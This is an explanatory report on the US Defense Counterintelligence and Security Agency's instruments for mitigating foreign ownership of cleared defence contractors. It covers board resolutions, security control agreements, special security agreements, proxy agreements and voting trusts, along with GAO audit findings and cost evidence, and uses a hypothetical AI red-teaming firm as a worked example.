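When DCSA finds that a foreign owner has put a contractor under FOCI, it usually responds with one of five standard instruments. From least to most restrictive, they are the board resolution, the security control agreement (SCA), the special security agreement (SSA), the proxy agreement and the voting trust. DCSA's choice depends mainly on whether the owner can put someone on the contractor's board and whether it controls the company, and less on the exact percentage it owns. Under the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program* (2014), a manual for the officials who run the system, no ownership threshold obliges DCSA to accept a particular plan.

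### Owners with a minority stake

A board resolution is normally enough when the foreign owner has too few votes to elect a director and no other right to a board seat. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a British citizen with 10 percent of the voting stock. In the resolution, the contractor's board names the shareholder and states the number and type of its shares. The board certifies that the shareholder does not need classified information and will not get it, and that the company can effectively deny the shareholder access to it. The board also promises not to give the shareholder's representatives any position from which they could influence classified work. It repeats the certification every year. The resolution does not change the board's membership or the owner's voting rights.

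DCSA also has a stricter version, the special board resolution. Kitzman lists it for minority owners when the remaining risks come from the company's operations and from influence. According to *Special Board Resolutions and QMPs*, a guide by the consultancy ISI Defense, the template relies on the rules about foreign ties other than ownership. Those rules allow DCSA to give individual directors oversight duties or require a special committee of executives. A contractor might get a special board resolution if a small foreign shareholder was also its biggest customer.

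DCSA uses an SCA when the foreign owner has a right to a board seat but does not control the contractor. Its example is a Danish corporation that owns 25 percent. The owner's representative, called an inside director, takes part in business decisions but gets no classified information. The contractor must add at least one outside director, who must be a cleared US citizen, and DCSA may ask for more. The contractor can still handle any information its clearance covers, presumably because Americans still control the company.

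### Owners in control

An SSA applies when an owner controls the contractor, through a majority of the shares or in some other way. The owner is represented on the board but cannot hold a majority of the seats. DCSA describes a board with three outside directors, one or two company officers with clearances, and one or two inside directors.

Outside directors must outnumber inside directors, but the manual lets DCSA decide whether they must also be a majority of the whole board. On a seven-member board of the kind DCSA describes, the three outside directors outnumber the owner's two, but they need at least one officer's vote for a majority. The officers are cleared US citizens, but they are less independent than the outside directors because their careers are in a company that belongs to the foreign owner.

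A proxy agreement takes the owner off the board altogether. The owner keeps its shares but gives the votes to at least three proxy holders, who are cleared US citizens approved by DCSA. All of them become directors, and they alone appoint and remove any others. Under DCSA's standard template, *Proxy Agreement With Respect to Capital Stock*, they vote as if they owned the shares and may not take direction from the owner. The company must also be able to survive as a business without the owner, with its own organisation and finances.

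A voting trust works in almost the same way, except that the owner also transfers legal title to its shares to the trustees. Both arrangements count as negation, and DCSA places no limit on the classified information the company can handle under either.

| Instrument | Usual situation | Board | What the owner keeps | What the owner loses | What the contractor may handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
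| Board resolution | Minority stake, no right to a seat | No change | Shares and votes | Access to classified information and any post with influence over classified work | Anything its clearance covers |
| SCA | Minority stake with a right to a seat, no control | At least one outside director alongside the owner's | Votes, a seat and a voice in the business | Access to classified information | Anything its clearance covers |
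| SSA | Control | More outside than inside directors, plus cleared officers | Seats, a voice in the business and often a veto over a sale or merger | A board majority and access to classified information | Up to Secret; more only with a special finding or an exemption |
| Proxy agreement | Control | At least three proxy holders and any directors they appoint | Shares, dividends, financial reports and a say in a few major decisions | Votes, board seats and nearly all influence over management | Anything its clearance covers |
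| Voting trust | Control | Three trustees and any directors they appoint | The economic benefit of the shares and a say in the same decisions | All of the above, and legal title | Anything its clearance covers |

Some owners refuse all five agreements. DCSA can then grant a limited clearance for a single, narrowly defined contract, but only in exceptional circumstances. The agency that wants the work done has to show that the company's access is essential and accept the risk of leaving the FOCI in place.

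### The national-interest finding

A contractor under an SSA can handle Confidential and Secret information like any other cleared company. It needs further permission for five categories known as proscribed information:

- Top Secret information
- sensitive compartmented information, which comes from intelligence sources and methods
- special access programmes, which are secret projects with a restricted list of participants
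- communications security material, such as codes and encryption equipment
- Restricted Data, which mostly concerns nuclear weapons

Before the company sees any of this, the government must find that the company's access is consistent with US national security interests. The agency that awards the contract makes this finding under the 2014 manual, but DCSA makes it under the current text of section 117.11 in eCFR.

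For three of the categories, another agency must also agree: the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for compartmented information, the National Security Agency for communications security, and the Department of Energy for Restricted Data. Under Section 2004.34, also in eCFR, each agency has 30 days to answer. An agency that wants more information can take longer if it sends an update every 30 days, so the process has no firm end date. The company can start work on one category while it waits for a decision on another.

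A finding can cover one contract or a whole programme, and it normally remains in force after a renewal. DCSA must reconsider it if the foreign ownership changes materially or the company's security record falls below satisfactory. The finding applies only to the contractor and does not entitle the foreign owner to any access.

Congress has removed the requirement for some allied owners. The Defense Department's *32 CFR p117 National Industrial Security Prog Op Manual NISPOM 2020* (2020) implemented section 842 of a 2018 law, which exempts certain companies under an SSA if they belong to the National Technology and Industrial Base, a legal grouping that covers the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. An American subsidiary of a British company may therefore get Top Secret work without the finding that a German company's subsidiary needs. The British parent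 still has to sign an SSA and follow all the agreement's other rules.

The rules are stricter when a foreign government controls the company's owner. The Defense Department then cannot award the company a contract involving proscribed information unless the Secretary of Defense or a delegate grants a waiver. The company does not need a waiver if it operates under a proxy agreement or voting trust.

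### One contractor at 8, 30 and 100 percent

Suppose the American firm from the earlier example, which red-teams models for the Defense Department, has one Secret and one Top Secret contract. A German software company buys into it in stages.

The German company owns 8 percent of the firm and has no board seat. Its stake is above the 5 percent line on the SF 328, so the firm has to declare it, but DCSA would probably accept a board resolution. With a resolution, the firm needs no outside director and both contracts continue. The German company can vote at shareholders' meetings and read whatever the firm sends to its shareholders. According to *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* (Brower and Capito, 2025), a resolution would probably not be enough if the German company had also negotiated a veto over the board's decisions. Brower and Capito are partners at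 a law firm that advises foreign investors.

A 30 percent stake with one board seat usually calls for an SCA. The firm appoints at least one outside director and sets up a security committee that the German director cannot join. The German director takes part in decisions on prices, hiring and sales, but does not attend when the committee discusses classified work. Both contracts continue without a national-interest finding. DCSA could still decide that 30 percent amounts to control, for instance if thousands of small shareholders own the rest and rarely vote. It could then require an SSA.

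If the German company owns 100 percent of the firm, it can have one or two directors under an SSA, and the Secret contract continues. The firm can keep the Top Secret contract unchanged under the SSA only if DCSA makes a favourable finding. If DCSA refuses, the agency can change that contract so that the firm no longer needs Top Secret information, or move the contract to another contractor. The firm can also keep the contract by switching to a proxy agreement, but the German company then gives up its board seats and has little chance of combining the firm's work with its own.

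A wholly foreign-owned firm can handle more classified information under a proxy agreement than under a special security agreement (SSA). An owner that bought the firm for steady income from government contracts might accept a proxy agreement, but one that wanted the firm's testing methods for its own products would have much less reason to.

Brower and Capito suggest moving the classified business into a lower subsidiary, so that the FOCI agreement restricts only that subsidiary. This works only if the subsidiary can support itself. The move would also leave the firm's commercial testing, and everything its private customers had given it, outside the agreement.

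If the purchase closes before an acceptable agreement is in place, the manual directs DCSA to invalidate the firm's clearance until the firm submits an acceptable plan and agrees to temporary safeguards. In the meantime, the firm may continue its existing classified contracts only if the agency needs the work.

### Decisions that a proxy owner keeps

A proxy agreement does not separate the owner from its investment completely. Section 117.11 allows the agreement to require the owner's approval for:

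- selling the company's assets or a substantial part of them
- pledging or mortgaging its assets or shares
- a merger, consolidation or reorganisation
- dissolving the company
- filing for bankruptcy

These decisions could destroy the value of the shares, and few investors would buy a company if strangers could make them alone. As an exception, the template lets the proxy holders pledge assets without the owner's approval when they borrow for working capital or capital improvements. Any of the other actions is void without that approval.

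Under the template, the owner can also start a merger or a sale of the business. If the owner asks for one in writing, the proxy holders must take the steps needed to recommend or approve it. They consult the owner about the legal requirements, but the template gives them no general right to refuse because they prefer a different buyer.

The owner can also sell its shares. It has to tell DCSA in writing before anyone signs a sales agreement, and a new foreign owner would take the shares subject to the proxy. If an American company that is not under FOCI buys all the shares, DCSA can end the proxy agreement. The agreement's restrictions would then stop applying, even if the buyer competed with the contractor's customers.

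Under an SSA, the foreign parent keeps its votes, so it starts with more influence. Brower and Capito point out that the SSA template also lets the parent keep any existing power to block a merger, dissolution, voluntary bankruptcy or sale of substantially all the company's assets.

### Who counts as independent

Outside directors, proxy holders and trustees must all be US citizens living in the United States, with clearances as high as the company's. They must also be completely disinterested, with no earlier involvement with the contractor, its affiliates or the foreign owner. DCSA can consider other circumstances, including how many boards a person sits on and how long they have served on them.

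An outside director has to keep the owner separate from the company's classified work, while a proxy holder or trustee has to insulate the whole company from the owner. The proxy template gives a more detailed test for prior involvement. It rules out anyone who has had a contractual, financial or employment relationship with the company or its owner, and forbids proxy holders to form new ties while they serve. Serving under a FOCI agreement does not itself count as prior involvement, so the same person can stay on when the agreement is renewed.

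The owner has more influence over these appointments than the test suggests. It nominates the first proxy holders, subject to DCSA's approval, and negotiates their pay. After that, the template limits the owner's influence. The company pays the proxy holders, and nobody can change the terms during their tenure, so the owner cannot offer a raise for a favourable decision. When one of them leaves, the others nominate a successor. The owner can veto a nominee without giving a reason, but if it rejects three in a row, the third takes the post with DCSA's approval unless the owner appeals for reasonable cause.

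Removing a proxy holder is harder. The owner can do it without DCSA's permission only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and must give DCSA at least 20 days' notice. The owner needs DCSA's permission to remove a proxy holder for breaking the agreement, which includes failing to protect the owner's legitimate economic interests.

The template requires proxy holders to act first in the US national interest and then, where the two do not conflict, in the interests of the company and its shareholders. Brower and Capito argue that this can leave a foreign owner unable to fix a badly run subsidiary. For example, an outside director who resents being replaced may tell the government that the parent is trying to take improper control. This is an investor's complaint, and a director whom the owner could easily dismiss would be of little use to the government.

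### The security committee

Under every instrument except the board resolution, the contractor has to set up a permanent government security committee. Its members are the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, and any directors who are company officers and have clearances. The foreign owner's representatives are not members. The committee is responsible for the company's security policies and has to ensure that violations are investigated promptly and reported.

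The committee depends on two employees for day-to-day work. The facility security officer is its main adviser on classified information and runs the FOCI controls inside the company. Management cannot replace this officer without the committee chair's agreement, which gives the officer some protection when refusing a request from management. A technology control officer does the same kind of work for export-controlled information, meaning unclassified technical information that the company needs government authorisation to send abroad or share with foreigners.

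DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* calls for outside directors and proxy holders to attend board and committee meetings every quarter. They must also put the company's control plans in place and check that people follow them. The proxy template is less strict about attendance. It requires the proxy holders to meet at least four times a year, but each holder needs to attend only half of the official meetings, or fewer with good cause.

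### The control plans

Most of the practical separation between the contractor and its parent comes from written plans that DCSA approves. These plans supplement the main agreement, so the parties can change them without renegotiating the whole agreement. Kitzman lists them as available at any level of foreign ownership, though the manual requires some of them only under the stricter agreements.

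The technology control plan keeps employees and visitors who are not US citizens from seeing information they are not authorised to see. It can require special badges, escorts and separate work areas. A company needs such a plan even if nobody from the parent visits, because its own staff may include foreign citizens.

The electronic communications plan separates the contractor's networks from its parent's. It must include a detailed diagram showing which networks the two companies share and which the parent cannot reach. Where appropriate, it also covers firewalls, remote administration, monitoring and separate email servers. In the proxy template, "electronic communications" also includes telephone calls, video meetings and instant messages. The plan is meant to prevent leaks and to stop the parent from using these channels to steer classified work. The manual requires a plan under an SSA,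 proxy agreement or voting trust, but not automatically under an SCA.

The affiliated operations plan covers services and projects the contractor shares with other companies in its parent's group. Mondaq's *For companies operating under approved FOCI mitigation plans* gives payroll, health insurance, some personnel work and legal services as examples. Sharing them saves money, but a parent that runs the contractor's payroll can learn who works there, and one that manages its computers may be able to read its files.

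The company first has to find out what it shares. DSS's *Navigating the Affiliated Operations Plan*, published when DCSA was still the Defense Security Service (DSS), describes how it then identifies the risks of each service, works out safeguards with the staff concerned and submits them for approval. The proxy template sets different approval rules for different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who has to approve it |
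|---|---|
| Employees of one company working for the other | DCSA, in advance |
| An outside supplier, such as an accounting firm, that serves both companies | A majority of the security committee, though DCSA can make it reverse the decision |
| Contracts on ordinary commercial terms and joint research or marketing | A majority of the security committee, in advance |
| Other services or products that one company provides to the other | DCSA, in advance |
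| The parent's technology, when the contractor uses it on classified contracts | No separate approval, but the contractor must notify the agency concerned |

If DCSA discovers a shared service that nobody approved, it may lower the company's security rating. Brower and Capito find that DCSA's template for the plan prohibits most cooperation between affiliates or requires prior approval for it. They advise companies to negotiate the services they need at the start, which takes longer but is almost always better than signing the template and asking for exceptions later.

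The facilities location plan covers physical distance. A contractor generally cannot share an address with its foreign parent or an affiliate. If their sites are close together, DCSA reviews floor plans to decide whether the arrangement is acceptable. DSS's *Facilities Location Plan Template* (2012) called for companies to mark shared parking lots, cafeterias and gyms, presumably because employees of the different companies could talk there.

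The proxy template also regulates personal contact. Anyone from the parent who wants to visit the contractor must send the security officer a written request stating the purpose, and a proxy holder decides whether to allow it. The same rule covers meetings elsewhere, and the committee can extend it to video calls. Employees of the two companies can meet socially without permission but must report the meeting afterwards. Under an SSA, the parent can make routine business visits, and the committee decides how much notice the parent must give.

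The parent also cannot recruit the contractor's employees without the committee's approval. This rule helps protect what employees know, which none of the network controls can do. As written, it applies only while the proxy agreement is in force.

### Annual reports, meetings and remedies

DCSA meets the security committee at least once a year to discuss whether the agreement is working and whether anyone has broken it. The committee's chair also sends DCSA an annual report on how the company has carried out its duties and any changes to its security procedures, management or ownership. The report must describe every act of noncompliance in detail, including accidental ones, and explain what the company did about each. Under the proxy template, the chair and the chief executive submit the report together.

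The template also requires some evidence. The company must confirm that it has reviewed the records of visits and communications with its parent. It must also list, in order, every transfer of classified or export-controlled information to the parent's group and cite the authorisation for each. DCSA can compare this list with the company's own records. Unrecorded informal conversations are harder to check, because the contractor is the main source of information about its own violations.

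If there is a material breach of a proxy agreement, the government can use any of these remedies:

- move the classified contracts to another qualified company, at the contractor's expense
- cancel the contracts and refuse to award new ones
- revoke the contractor's clearance
- suspend or bar the contractor from all federal contracts

The government can also add security measures without waiting for a breach, and prosecute anyone who has committed a crime. The contractual remedies would severely hurt a firm that depends on government work, but would matter much less to one that earns most of its money elsewhere. They also affect the contractor first, even if its parent caused the breach. The parent loses money because its shares lose value, but the template doesn't provide for a fine on the parent or a forced sale.

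A proxy agreement or SSA runs for five years. A proxy agreement then continues for 30 days at a time until the parties replace it, so a delay in negotiations does not restore the owner's voting rights.

### A request for a file

Suppose the German company now owns the whole firm under a proxy agreement, and an engineer in Munich emails a tester in Virginia to ask for the results of a recent red-teaming exercise. The template has no separate procedure for such requests. Its general rules determine most of what happens, and the firm's own plans would settle some of the details.

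The email arrives on the firm's own server, which the Munich office cannot search. The tester should pass the request to the security officer, who has to find out what kind of information the file contains.

If the file is classified, the firm refuses the German company's request. In the proxy agreement, that company promised not to seek or accept classified information except as the law allows, so the request may be a violation. The firm then has to report the request to DCSA promptly, even though it sent nothing.

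If the file is unclassified but export-controlled, the technology control officer checks whether the firm has government authorisation to send it to Germany. The firm can send the file only if it has that authorisation, and it has to include the transfer in its next annual report.

The protection is weaker if the file is neither, for example if it describes successful attacks on a private customer's model. A tester would need approval to start supplying such results to help the German company improve its products, because that would be a shared service or a commercial arrangement. But the proxy holders could approve a commercial arrangement by majority vote. They would judge whether it threatened classified work or the firm's independence, and the template does not require them to ask the customer. The customer would have to rely on its own contract with the firm.

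The German company could also learn about customers' orders without asking for the file. The template allows the firm to give its owner financial data, which might be broken down by customer, and requires it to answer written questions about the data through the proxy holders. The owner promises not to pass on trade secrets that the firm has marked as confidential, but this promise does not stop the owner from using what it learns.

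Suppose the engineer's manager then telephones the tester and insists on an answer. The communications plan also covers telephone calls. If the proxy holders think the German company is trying to exert forbidden influence, they must report it to DCSA immediately. If the manager asks to come to Virginia instead, a proxy holder must confirm a decision in writing within six days of the security officer receiving the request. The committee reviews the records at its next meeting, and DCSA can inspect them.

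All this depends on the tester reporting the request. If the tester photographs the results and sends them from a personal phone, the firm's network controls would probably never detect it. DCSA could punish the firm if it found out, but the engineer in Munich would still have the results.

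## What audits and research show about FOCI mitigation

There is no good public measure of how often foreign owners get secrets out of companies under FOCI agreements. The US government refuses to release even a list of these companies, because it thinks spies and terrorists could use one. Law professor Andrew Verstein's *The Corporate Governance of National Security* (2018) therefore relies on records requests, archives and interviews with officials, lawyers and company directors. Most of the other evidence comes from GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its auditors have mainly checked whether contractors reported their foreign ties, whether directors supervised the companies and whether the government inspected them.

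The auditors found many broken rules, but these violations did not necessarily expose secrets. Defense Department officials knew of no case in which an SSA had led to a leak, according to GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1990), testimony to Congress. Officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought SSAs protected secrets as well as the other agreements did. Most of the security officials GAO interviewed disagreed and thought the policy was inadequate for the number of SSAs and the sensitivity of the contracts.

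The lack of known leaks is only weak evidence that the agreements work. GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1996) pointed out that a company may never learn that a foreign intelligence agency has targeted it. The report did not examine whether anyone had obtained classified information without permission.

### Late reports and missing protection

The clearest examples of gaps in protection come from 2005. Between June 2004 and May 2005, GAO auditors visited nine field offices of DSS (now DCSA). They examined 27 contractors' case files, visited eight of the contractors, and came across five long delays.

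| What happened | Length of delay | How DSS learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor gave a subcontract to a foreign company | 21 months before it reported this | The contractor eventually reported it |
| A foreign citizen sat on a contractor's board | 15 months before DSS knew | GAO's auditors discovered it |
| A contractor made a foreign citizen its president | 9 months before DSS knew | A DSS employee saw it on the contractor's website |
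| A foreign company bought a contractor, which kept operating without protective measures | At least 6 months | The contractor's officials said they had reported the purchase |
| A foreign buyer took over another contractor, which also kept operating without them | 2 months | Not stated |

These cases show that DSS had no reliable way of noticing such delays. The SF 328 had no question about when a foreign tie had begun, and the operating manual required contractors to report material changes but set no deadline. DSS staff told the auditors that some contractors reported changes at once, while others did so months later or not at all. The auditors did not choose the 27 files at random, so the cases don't show how common the delays were.

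The company's officials said they had told DSS about the purchase, so faster reporting would not have closed the six-month gap. The manual said DSS "shall" suspend the clearance of a contractor under FOCI that lacks protective measures, but officials at both foreign-bought contractors said DSS had not suspended theirs. Some field offices suspended a clearance as soon as they learned of the problem, while others rarely did so if the contractor was cooperating. Today's rules are closer to the more lenient practice.

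DSS also did not know how many contractors were under FOCI agreements. Its headquarters kept central records of voting trusts, proxy agreements and SSAs, but field offices kept information about SCAs, board resolutions and limited clearances in paper files. Nobody combined the annual compliance reports, so DSS could not tell whether contractors' compliance with their agreements was getting better or worse.

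About 221 industrial security representatives did much of the work, overseeing more than 11,000 facilities, or roughly 50 each. They had to trace ownership through parent companies, share classes and loan agreements, but DSS did not require them to have any financial or legal training. Some had little practice because they had few or no FOCI cases. The field offices had no access to commercial databases of company records, so representatives checked a contractor's answers by searching the internet or asking the contractor for more information. Two representatives told the auditors that they had not held the required annual meetings with a company under a FOCI agreement.

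### The Pentagon's reply

The Defense Department replied in June 2005 that the process was adequate. It rejected seven of GAO's eight recommendations and accepted part of the other. It argued that knowing the dates of foreign transactions would not help protect classified information. It also said that fewer than 3 percent of about 12,000 cleared companies had any FOCI mitigation, so most representatives did not need more support in handling it. GAO answered that the department could not know this percentage because DSS did not count all the agreements.

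The department's strongest argument was that a foreign owner can get classified information only if a cleared American breaks the law by handing it over. None of the five cases involved a proven leak, and a foreign director without a clearance had no right to see classified information. But if criminal law were enough, there would be little need for outside directors or separate computer networks. The argument also doesn't address interference. A foreign national serving as company president could harm a classified contract by cutting its staff, without seeing any classified information. GAO warned that without changes, DSS would continue to operate on "blind faith".

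According to Verstein, DSS said by 2011 that it had carried out all of GAO's recommendations. That same year, its director told employees that the agency had been "remiss" in its "fundamental oversight responsibilities". Both statements could be true, because an agency can collect the data auditors ask for without acting on it.

### Directors who left oversight to the company

Outside directors and proxy holders are supposed to catch what government inspectors miss. In August 1994, 54 companies operated under voting trusts, proxy agreements or SSAs, with classified contracts worth $5.4 billion in total. GAO examined 13 of them closely, along with one more company that had a unique agreement. It chose companies with sensitive work or foreign-government owners, among others, so the results may not be typical.

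At most of the 14 companies, the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees did little oversight. They attended four scheduled meetings a year and made sure the company had security policies, but they did not check whether anyone followed them. They usually left supervising the foreign owner's visits to the company's security officer, who tended to know little about the company's business or defence programmes.

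At several companies, the auditors counted hundreds of visits to supervise, and some visitors stayed for long periods. Many were engineers and other technical staff, often working under government-approved contracts or export licences. Employees were supposed to report what they had discussed with each visitor. Almost all the reports the auditors read gave only people's names and the programme's title, so a director could not have used them to tell whether an engineer had said too much.

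The visiting rules had also become looser. A Defense Department official explained that whenever the department relaxed the rules for one company, other companies' lawyers used that agreement as the starting point for their own negotiations. Two decades later, though, nearly everyone Verstein interviewed outside government complained that DSS stuck rigidly to its standard forms. Companies are less happy with this stricter approach, but it probably makes the agreements easier to inspect.

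The auditors found apparent conflicts of interest at four of the 14 companies. Proxy holders at two companies were also the chief executives. They received up to $50,000 a year to protect the government's interests and more than $100,000 to run the foreign-owned business. The current proxy template should prevent this if DCSA enforces it. According to Verstein, one proxy holder stayed in place even after the government learned of such a conflict.

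Verstein describes another proxy holder, whose consulting firm did substantial business with the foreign owner, and cites GAO's 2005 report, but that report contains no such case. He may have meant the 1996 report, which he misnumbers as NSIAD-96-94 instead of NSIAD-96-64.

The Defense Department agreed with most of GAO's 1996 report, including that foreign owners had a great deal of access to their American companies, which the department said was legal. It accepted that some directors should do more but denied that most did little. It preferred to encourage directors to improve rather than require them to. GAO replied that both it and the department had seen directors reject this encouragement.

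In 1993 the Defense Intelligence Agency and DCSA's predecessor surveyed foreign-owned contractors and concluded that the most successful directors had their own ways of checking whether the company was following its agreement, while those who relied mainly on management were less successful. At the companies GAO visited, the more active directors interviewed technical staff after visits, came to the company more than four times a year and asked whether exclusive deals with the owner were hurting the business. An AI developer that wanted outside directors at a vendor could ask for the same practices.

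Verstein offers several reasons why directors might not resist an owner. The owner nominates them, and many would like seats on other foreign-owned companies' boards, which they could lose out on if they were known for being difficult. Most are retired military or intelligence officers, who may be inclined to trust former colleagues now employed by the parent company. As outsiders, they also depend on managers for information. These reasons are plausible, but they come from interviews and from research on ordinary company boards. Nobody has tested whether directors who sit on several foreign-owned companies' boards supervise less strictly.

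Verstein also found that companies find it very hard to replace a weak director. DSS treated requests for removal with suspicion, which protected good and bad directors alike. One former senior DSS official could not recall any removals in five years. Interviewees told Verstein about a retired senior officer who could not use a laptop and another whose jargon only a long-serving assistant could interpret.

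### Exceptions and slow decisions

Exceptions have also weakened the limit on what SSA companies may handle. At the time of GAO's 1996 review, at least 12 of the 33 SSA companies had exceptions that let them see Top Secret or other highly restricted information, covering at least 47 contracts. There may have been more, because the department could not always acknowledge secret programmes to auditors who were not cleared for them.

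The contracting officers who asked for exceptions often had a reason to want them. Military security officials told GAO in 1990 that these officers disliked ending contracts after a foreign purchase. Verstein recounts that the officers tended to propose a national-interest finding and did not always look for an American-owned supplier. DCSA now makes that decision.

By 2014 the department had the opposite problem and was making decisions too slowly. Its inspector general reported a "significant backlog" of national-interest decisions and blamed policies that left responsibilities unclear, according to Inside Defense. The inspector general also found that the department had no central database of the forms setting out each classified contract's security requirements. Without one, officials would have struggled to quickly identify the secrets at stake when a foreign company bought a contractor.

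The department accepted both main recommendations, which were to write clearer guidance and create a database, but declined for the time being to put DSS in charge of the database. It has since built a system for these forms, which DCSA is now updating.

### DCSA's capacity in 2026

GAO's April 2026 report covers DCSA's whole industrial security programme, and very little of it is about FOCI. It provides good evidence of how many staff DCSA has for checking contractors of every kind. None of its four recommendations concerns FOCI agreements, and it does not count the agreements, give security ratings for the companies that have them or test whether the agreements work.

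| Fiscal year | Spending on industrial security | Field staff | All industrial security staff | Security reviews completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $109.4 million | 319 | 400 | 49 |
| 2022 | $103.7 million | 310 | 412 | 2,775 |
| 2023 | $102.8 million | 294 | 394 | 3,618 |
| 2024 | $139.0 million | 293 | 403 | 4,692 |
| 2025 | $163.2 million | 329 | 479 | 4,634 |

DCSA blamed the pandemic for the low numbers of reviews in 2021 and 2022. In 2023, its rules required it to review 9,611 facilities, and it reviewed 38 percent of them. If the number required has stayed about the same, it now reviews nearly half.

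Spending has risen much faster than the number of field staff. Part of the money went to developing a new data system. Of the 76 people DCSA added in 2025, 42 went to headquarters, partly to vet the ownership of companies with unclassified contracts.

In 2023, DCSA told the Pentagon that it had the resources to properly oversee only 25 to 30 percent of cleared contractors. It asked for money to hire more than 400 people over several years. By September 2025, the Pentagon had not adopted any of DCSA's proposed options. Pentagon officials said that DCSA had not shown clearly enough how the request related to policy requirements. They were considering longer intervals between reviews, which would reduce the calculated shortfall without increasing the number of facilities inspected.

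DCSA officials said they found 1.5 to 2.5 times more weaknesses for every year that a review was late. GAO held 12 discussion groups with 80 field employees. In ten groups, employees said long gaps between reviews increased the risk, and in eight, they said in-person visits were essential. In six, they said a company that inspected itself carelessly usually had security problems.

DCSA probably gives companies under FOCI more attention than average. It is supposed to review them every 12 months, but can wait 18 months for many other facilities. Its 2024 guidance listed FOCI facilities that had gone more than 18 months without a review among its main risks. DCSA also excludes FOCI facilities from a centre that remotely oversees thousands of lower-risk ones. But GAO did not report how many FOCI facilities DCSA reviews on time. The work is unevenly spread, since one of DCSA's four regions has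 about 45 percent of FOCI facilities.

Slow paperwork can also delay protection after a sale. Industry representatives told GAO that DCSA could take a year to approve a change, such as new ownership, in its data system. The system accepted only one change at a time, so a company that got a new owner and then a new chief executive might have to wait twice.

DCSA recorded 815 security violations that were open at some point in fiscal year 2025, and contractors had reported most of them. This is some evidence that self-reporting works, but most of the violations were "data spills", in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. A company has less reason to hide such an accident than to hide pressure applied by the owner that pays its managers.

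### Security ratings of foreign-owned contractors

The best test of the agreements would compare how well companies protect secrets with and without them. Verstein came closest to this, using figures that DSS released in August 2015 in response to a records request. At that time, 393 companies had an SCA, an SSA or a proxy agreement, and 76 of them had proxy holders. The count excluded companies with only a board resolution. In 1994, 21 companies had a proxy agreement or a voting trust, so the strictest arrangements had become much more common by 2015. GAO's 2026 report does not update these figures.

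After each review, DCSA gives a facility one of five ratings: superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. Verstein's sources allow two comparisons.

| Rating | Companies under FOCI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Commendable | 19.05 percent in fiscal year 2014 | 17 percent of defence industry facilities in fiscal year 2012 |
| Marginal or unsatisfactory | 1.7 percent, in a 2011 report | 0.7 percent of companies not under FOCI, in the same report |

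FOCI companies look slightly better than others on commendable ratings and worse on poor ratings, but neither difference involves many companies. If there were 393 companies in each case, the differences would amount to about eight more commendable ratings than expected and about seven companies with poor ratings instead of three. The commendable ratings also come from different years, and inspectors may have become more or less generous in between.

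Even a large difference would not show what effect the agreements had, because inspectors visit FOCI companies more often. Frequent visits could lower a company's rating by uncovering more problems, or raise it by getting problems fixed sooner. Verstein points out that this attention, rather than the changes to the board, may keep these companies secure. If so, a customer that put outside directors on a vendor's board but never inspected the vendor would get much less protection than the government does.

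The companies with agreements are also not a representative sample of those that foreign owners might buy. An owner that already takes security seriously gives up little by signing, while one that wants to merge the two companies' work may look for a different target. The companies that sign might have earned good ratings even without an agreement.

A better study would follow the same contractors before and after foreign buyers acquire them, with equally frequent inspections throughout. DCSA presumably has many of the records needed but has not published them. Even then, the ratings would measure how well a company follows security rules, which is only indirect evidence of whether its owner has learned anything it shouldn't.

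### BAE and the F-35 reports

A FOCI agreement can fail at a company the government depends on. The American business of BAE Systems, a British defence company, was a major supplier to the F-35 fighter programme. Its FOCI agreement required frequent and detailed disclosures to DSS. According to Verstein, who relies on a 2008 *Washington Post* article, BAE withheld security audit reports from the US government for two years.

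BAE said the reports were privileged, meaning it could legally keep them confidential. Companies have reasons to make such claims, since employees may speak more freely to auditors if outsiders will not read the results. Verstein calls BAE's claim false but does not give a fuller reply from the company. He also offers no evidence that anyone in Britain obtained F-35 secrets, reporting only that some people feared the parent company had gained too much control over the aircraft's design and production.

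The dispute is still troubling because, if a company can withhold evidence about its own conduct for two years, DCSA may not learn about a violation until long after it could have acted. The government may also be reluctant to take contracts away from a supplier it cannot easily replace. An AI developer could face the same difficulty with a vendor that supplied most of its training data.

### What the agreements cost

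The most visible cost is the directors' pay, which the company has to cover. Verstein's interviewees said most outside directors and proxy holders received less than $100,000 a year, though some posts paid about $200,000. One director in GAO's 1996 report received $50,000 for eight days' work. At $50,000 each, the minimum of three proxy holders would cost a company $150,000 a year. That is a small expense for a large data supplier, but it could equal a researcher's salary at a small firm that tests AI models.

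The pay also gives DSS officials who hope to become outside directors after retiring a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Many outside directors are former DSS officials, and one recent head of the agency sat on three boards. Some people hold ten or more such seats. DSS denied ever proposing candidates to companies, but it could veto their choices. Verstein argues that this process is less open than the Justice Department's, which involves a committee in choosing monitors for companies that have broken the law.

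Keeping the two companies' work apart can cost far more than paying the directors. One director told Verstein that a $2 billion company had spent $30 million to keep a single unclassified contract from undermining its classified ones. A senior DSS official responded that breaking the rules would have cost the company $2 billion. Companies may pass such costs on to the government through higher prices, though nobody has measured how much.

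The rules can also help managers who want to keep their jobs. In a 1980s court case, the American ink maker Sun Chemical argued that a Japanese company should be barred from buying more of its shares because this would endanger its classified work. The danger may have been real, but the argument also suited managers who did not want a new owner.

The best-documented cost is a lower sale price. In April 1992 the French electronics company Thomson-CSF agreed to pay $450 million for the missile division of LTV, an American conglomerate that had gone bankrupt in 1986. The French government owned most of Thomson, and the division needed access to highly restricted information, including communications security material.

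Thomson expected to get an SSA, with some seats on the board, because it thought the most sensitive information could be kept separate from the rest of the work and because France was a NATO ally. The Pentagon's security officials pressed for a proxy agreement, which would have given Thomson no seats. Thomson wanted a say in the chief executive's pay and position, and the right to approve budgets and acquisitions. It withdrew, and Lockheed and Martin Marietta then jointly offered $385 million. They refused to go higher, although the bankruptcy judge repeatedly urged them to.

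Verstein treats the $65 million difference, about 14 percent of Thomson's price, as a minimum estimate of what the security demands cost. He adds the $20 million Thomson had promised LTV if the deal fell through, which brings his estimate to $85 million. These figures come from one unusual sale, and part of the gap may reflect how much more useful the division was to Thomson than to the American bidders, who also had less reason to raise their offer once their main rival had gone. LTV and its creditors bore the loss, not the government that had insisted on the proxy agreement.

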